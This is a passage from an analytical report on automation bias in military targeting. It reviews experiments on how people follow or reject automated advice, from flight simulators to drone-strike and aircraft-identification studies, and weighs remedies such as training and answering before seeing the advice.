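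In another experiment, teams with shared displays were slower at first, probably because the displays took up attention, but the practice helped them later. A short trial could therefore make a useful display seem harmful.

### From the laboratory to a decision to fire

The map game contained only genuine targets and no civilians, airliners or hospitals, so players could be slow but could not kill the wrong person. The Tomahawk operators followed orders and fixed rules when they redirected missiles. Results like these are relevant to combat power, but they don't show whether more information leads people to shoot more civilians.

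As in the TADMUS tests, nobody in these experiments expected to die. *Networked Fire Chief* (Omodei, Elliott and colleagues, 2005) describes a wildfire simulator for studying unsafe decisions and distinguishes its physical fidelity from its psychological fidelity. A simulation can look nothing like a command post and still place similar demands on a person's judgment. A plain map with targets appearing every 15 seconds may therefore be a fair model of a busy operations room, though not of one where people are frightened.

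The findings on confidence probably apply best to drone surveillance, because analysts watching a car, like clinicians with a thick file, have time, ambiguous evidence and little feedback. The findings apply poorly to a fact that could settle what the target is. Slovic's handicappers first received the five facts they considered most useful, so by their own judgment everything that came later was less useful. The Kunduz hospital's entry on the no-strike list would have been far more useful to the gunship's crew than anything they had, and Slovic's experiment gives no reason to withhold such information.

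The experiments on message traffic fit the case of the ground commander in Uruzgan, who had too much to follow at once. Ockerman and colleagues add that people working at a distance find it hard to tell when a teammate is overloaded, because he often just goes silent, so they don't take over any of his work. The experiments have little bearing on the Patriot crews of 2003, who had few outside sources of information and only seconds to use them.

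A closer test would mix civilians with attackers, let crews hold fire, and vary only how much the crews could see. Researchers would need to count wrongful shots and missed attackers separately, because extra information could reduce one and increase the other. They would also need many trials. If a crew wrongly fires once in a thousand decisions, an experiment with a thousand decisions per group would produce an average of one such error in each, too few to tell a good display from a bad one.

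## Experiments on people who decide with automated advice

In the experiments on extra information, people received more facts but had to reach their own conclusions. A decision support system proposes a conclusion, such as a name for a target list or a missile to redirect. Armed forces respond to worries about these systems by promising that a person will make the final decision. This protects civilians only if that person notices when the system is wrong.

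Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people use automated advice by giving volunteers an automated adviser that sometimes fails. They count both forms of automation bias, which are errors of commission, where a volunteer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a volunteer misses something the machine did not flag.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored simulated flights with and without a computer aid. Skitka gives fuller results in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and several gauges. Over eight flights they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers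 told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average result per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.9 (82%) | 83.0 (94%) |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 0.2 (3%) | 2.4 (41%) |
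| Wrong instructions followed, of six | Not applicable | 3.9 (65%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, though checking the instruments would have shown that each was wrong. The published abstract emphasizes that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented this gap as a warning about modern cockpits. Students without the aid did outperform the others on the events where it failed, but students with the aid did better over all 100 events.

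On these averages, the aid raised a student's chance of responding correctly by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it failed. If people kept relying on it to the same degree, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented once it failed on more than about one event in five. It failed on 12%, so it reduced mistakes overall. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the mistakes on those 12 events had been twice as bad as the others, the students would have been better off without the aid. For an air-defence crew, shooting down an airliner because of a wrong label is far worse than reacting a little late to a harmless track.

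On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for following wrong instructions. A correlation cannot show which came first, but it suggests that people can doubt a machine and still rely on it to do the checking.

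### Redirecting missiles and identifying soldiers

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested advice on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, the main task in Cummings's chat experiment, to learn how much of the choice to automate. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this twice, once with symbols showing how a computer ranked the three candidate missiles. For half the students, the available intelligence included something the computer's formula could not take into account, so its ranking was wrong.

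The students decided faster with the ranking, but the experiment detected no overall change in accuracy. When the ranking was wrong, more of them chose the wrong missile, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to weigh, which may have made their problem harder, and each student saw the ranking only once. Cummings and Guerlain took the result as a reason for caution. In their next prototype, the computer still calculated which missiles could not reach the target and ruled them out, but it no longer recommended one.

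They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft and leave the pilot to work out what to do.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes a small version of IFF that soldiers can use, which sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target.

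*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a live-fire experiment in which 12 military police soldiers used rifles fitted with a combat identification aid while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to varying degrees. The aid worked either all the time or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability made a measurable difference. The experiment is unusual in using soldiers with loaded weapons, but 12 people are too few for a precise estimate of how much a better aid would help.

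Telling people how reliable the aid is seems to help them interpret a missing reply. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people identify targets in a simulation using a rifle-mounted aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. The informed group's readiness to fire matched the aid's true reliability more closely. The crew of the Gettysburg didn't have this kind of information about their IFF.

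### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to random advice from a robot. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but had not told them that the robot's opinions were random.

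| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot disagreed in half the trials, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much as these figures suggest. Advice that contained no information still reduced accuracy by a large amount.

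It is less clear that the participants were foolish. Suppose enemies and civilians are equally common, a person is right with probability *p*, and an adviser whose errors are independent of hers is right with probability *r*. When they disagree, the odds that the person is right are:

*p*(1 − *r*) to *r*(1 − *p*)

She should keep her answer if *p* is larger than *r*, and change it if *r* is larger. A person who is right 72% of the time should ignore a random adviser, but if the adviser were right 90% of the time, her answer would have only a 22% chance of being correct. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so by their own estimates, deferring to it made sense. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without evidence. It had told them it was fallible, and they never learned whether any answer was correct.

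The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text. They were somewhat less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

When the robot agreed with them, people became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot agreed and disagreed at random. Such agreement could make a commander confident enough to fire without adding any information, just as counting the same report twice could. This effect is harder to detect than the effect of disagreement because nobody changes an answer.

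Advice can also change what people are willing to accept. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About 48% of the cadets changed their answer, with almost the same share for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

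No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. But if advice caused most of the changes, the cadets' views on killing civilians depended heavily on the last recommendation they had heard. A targeting program that always presents military advantage first might have a similar effect, even if every fact it displays is correct.

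### Cadets and the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether familiarity with AI explains why some people over-rely on automated advice more than others. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person did ten rounds of identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its shape, with seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

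People who knew least about AI switched to its answer 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge have learned its limits.

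The switching rate is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because switching to correct advice is an improvement. The task was also hard. People averaged 53% correct in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The better evidence for the theory comes from people who did badly in practice. They used the AI's advice more accurately as their background in AI increased, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

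Three years later Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
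| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser had extensive testing and training | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were therefore less prone to automation bias than the public and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. They also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, which young members of the public hardly did. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed that advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose own answer was right, and the cadets' answers were probably right more often, so they had more opportunities to be misled.

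The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe counting rounds in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But the public's figures are based on 1,592 rounds, about as many as all the easy rounds in which that group had an AI adviser. They seem to include rounds in which the advice and the person's first answer were both correct, so a person who kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting the advice. If so, the true rate of aversion was lower in both groups, and the groups may have differed after all.

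Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, which no statistical adjustment can fully correct for.

The paper cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion and describes the crew as rejecting Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. But Aegis gave the crew accurate data but did not identify the airliner, so designers can learn little from the case about how people treat a machine's recommendations.

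### What people and AI achieve together

Military experiments are few, but researchers have run many on medicine, business and other civilian work. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

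On average, people with decision support did better than people working alone. That is the best general evidence in favour of such support, and a critic who wants crews to switch the software off has to explain why the military would be an exception. But the pair did worse than the better of the person and the system working alone. This is a warning to anyone who expects a human reviewer to remove a system's errors, because people tend to accept some of its wrong answers and overrule some of its right ones. The average also covers ordinary mistakes, so it is weak evidence about rare ones that kill dozens of people.

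The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging an error created more work. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. A target reviewer has a similar incentive if he can approve a name with one click but has to write a justification to reject it.

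Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involved much weaker models than those in use in late 2026. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the researchers scripted the advice instead of using a real model. Stronger models should be wrong less often, but people may then check them less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

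An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch half of its mistakes, so they act on a wrong answer in 5% of cases. Now suppose a better aid is wrong 1% of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its mistakes, so they act on a wrong answer in 0.9% of cases. Because they catch so few mistakes, the force now depends on the aid staying as accurate in war as it was in testing. If the enemy changed tactics and the aid's error rate rose to 10%, users who still caught only a tenth of its mistakes would act on a wrong answer in 9% of cases, compared with 5% for the first aid.

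### From volunteers to crews

As in the experiments on extra information, the volunteers did not think their lives were at risk. Fear could make a crew rely on a machine's answer because they have no time to think, or it could make them ignore the machine. The volunteers were mostly students or members of the public with no career at stake, and they had no commander demanding more targets.

The tasks were short as well. Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions with a robot that was new to them, while Patriot crews had been taught for years to trust their system. Long experience could help people judge a machine better if they learn when it was wrong. Without that feedback, months of apparently good advice may only make them check it less. The cadets who spent three months with an assistant are the closest to real users, but their final test was a moral choice with no correct answer.

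The advice was also wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments, much more often than it would be from a useful system. The results therefore give no good reason to expect officers to reverse two-thirds of their correct judgments, or to follow bad recommendations 3.9% of the time. The experiments do show that people will act on a machine's advice against better evidence, even after a warning and with the evidence in front of them. The cadets' results give some reason to think that selection or training can reduce the problem.

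### Remedies

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka tested several remedies. She had 144 students fly the same simulator, alone or in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. One group learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, and another that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

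| Remedy | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | Skitka, 144 students | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six |
| Order to verify every instruction | Same experiment | 3.84 to 3.31, which could be chance |
| "Verify" on the screen | Same experiment | No detectable effect |
| A second crew member | Same experiment | No detectable effect |
| Describing the adviser as well tested | Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults | Switching to AI advice rose by 1.7 percentage points |
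| The same description | Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets | Switching rose from 4.6% to 8.5% |
| An independent first answer | Holbrook and colleagues, 558 people | People still reversed 58% to 67% of answers after random disagreement |

The training about bias was a short explanation before the flights. It had a fairly large effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasted beyond that session.

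None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. Students still missed an average of about 1.85 of the six events that the aid had not announced. Warning people to question a machine's output does not make them look for what is missing from it. The officers who expected Maven to flag stale records needed protection against errors of omission.

Skitka's experiment found no benefit from adding a second crew member, which is discouraging for armed forces because they often rely on having several people in the room. The co-pilots had arithmetic problems to do, as real colleagues have other work, and each student may have left the checking to the other. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Its results don't support the idea that having a second person approve a target is worth as much as having that person investigate it independently.

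Telling people how reliable an automated aid is helps when they know how to use that information. It helped people using the rifle aid, who were told its reliability level, and cadets, who heard only a general description of how the adviser had been tested. It barely affected the wider public. A reliability figure can also mislead if conditions have changed since the test, as they had for Lavender's 90% figure.

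Forcing people to think before they see the advice looks more promising. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people planned healthy meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to commit to an answer before seeing it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people liked the more effective designs less, so a busy unit would be tempted to switch them off. A delay is also useless to a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile, though it would do little harm in the review of a building that planners chose weeks earlier.

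Making an independent judgment first is not enough to stop people from deferring to automated advice. Holbrook's participants, the members of the public from nine countries and the cadets all gave an answer before they heard any advice, and many still abandoned it. None of those experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether answering first helped a little. The more certain benefit of a first judgment is the record it leaves. If an officer writes down "civilian" before the software displays "militant", a supervisor can see the disagreement and ask what evidence resolved it.

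An analyst's first judgment may also be less independent of the program than it looks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took the AI away, and even applied its bias to ambiguous images. An analyst who has worked with a targeting program for months may have learned its mistakes in the same way, and will then agree with it before seeing its answer. A force could check for this by giving some of the same cases to analysts who have never used the program.
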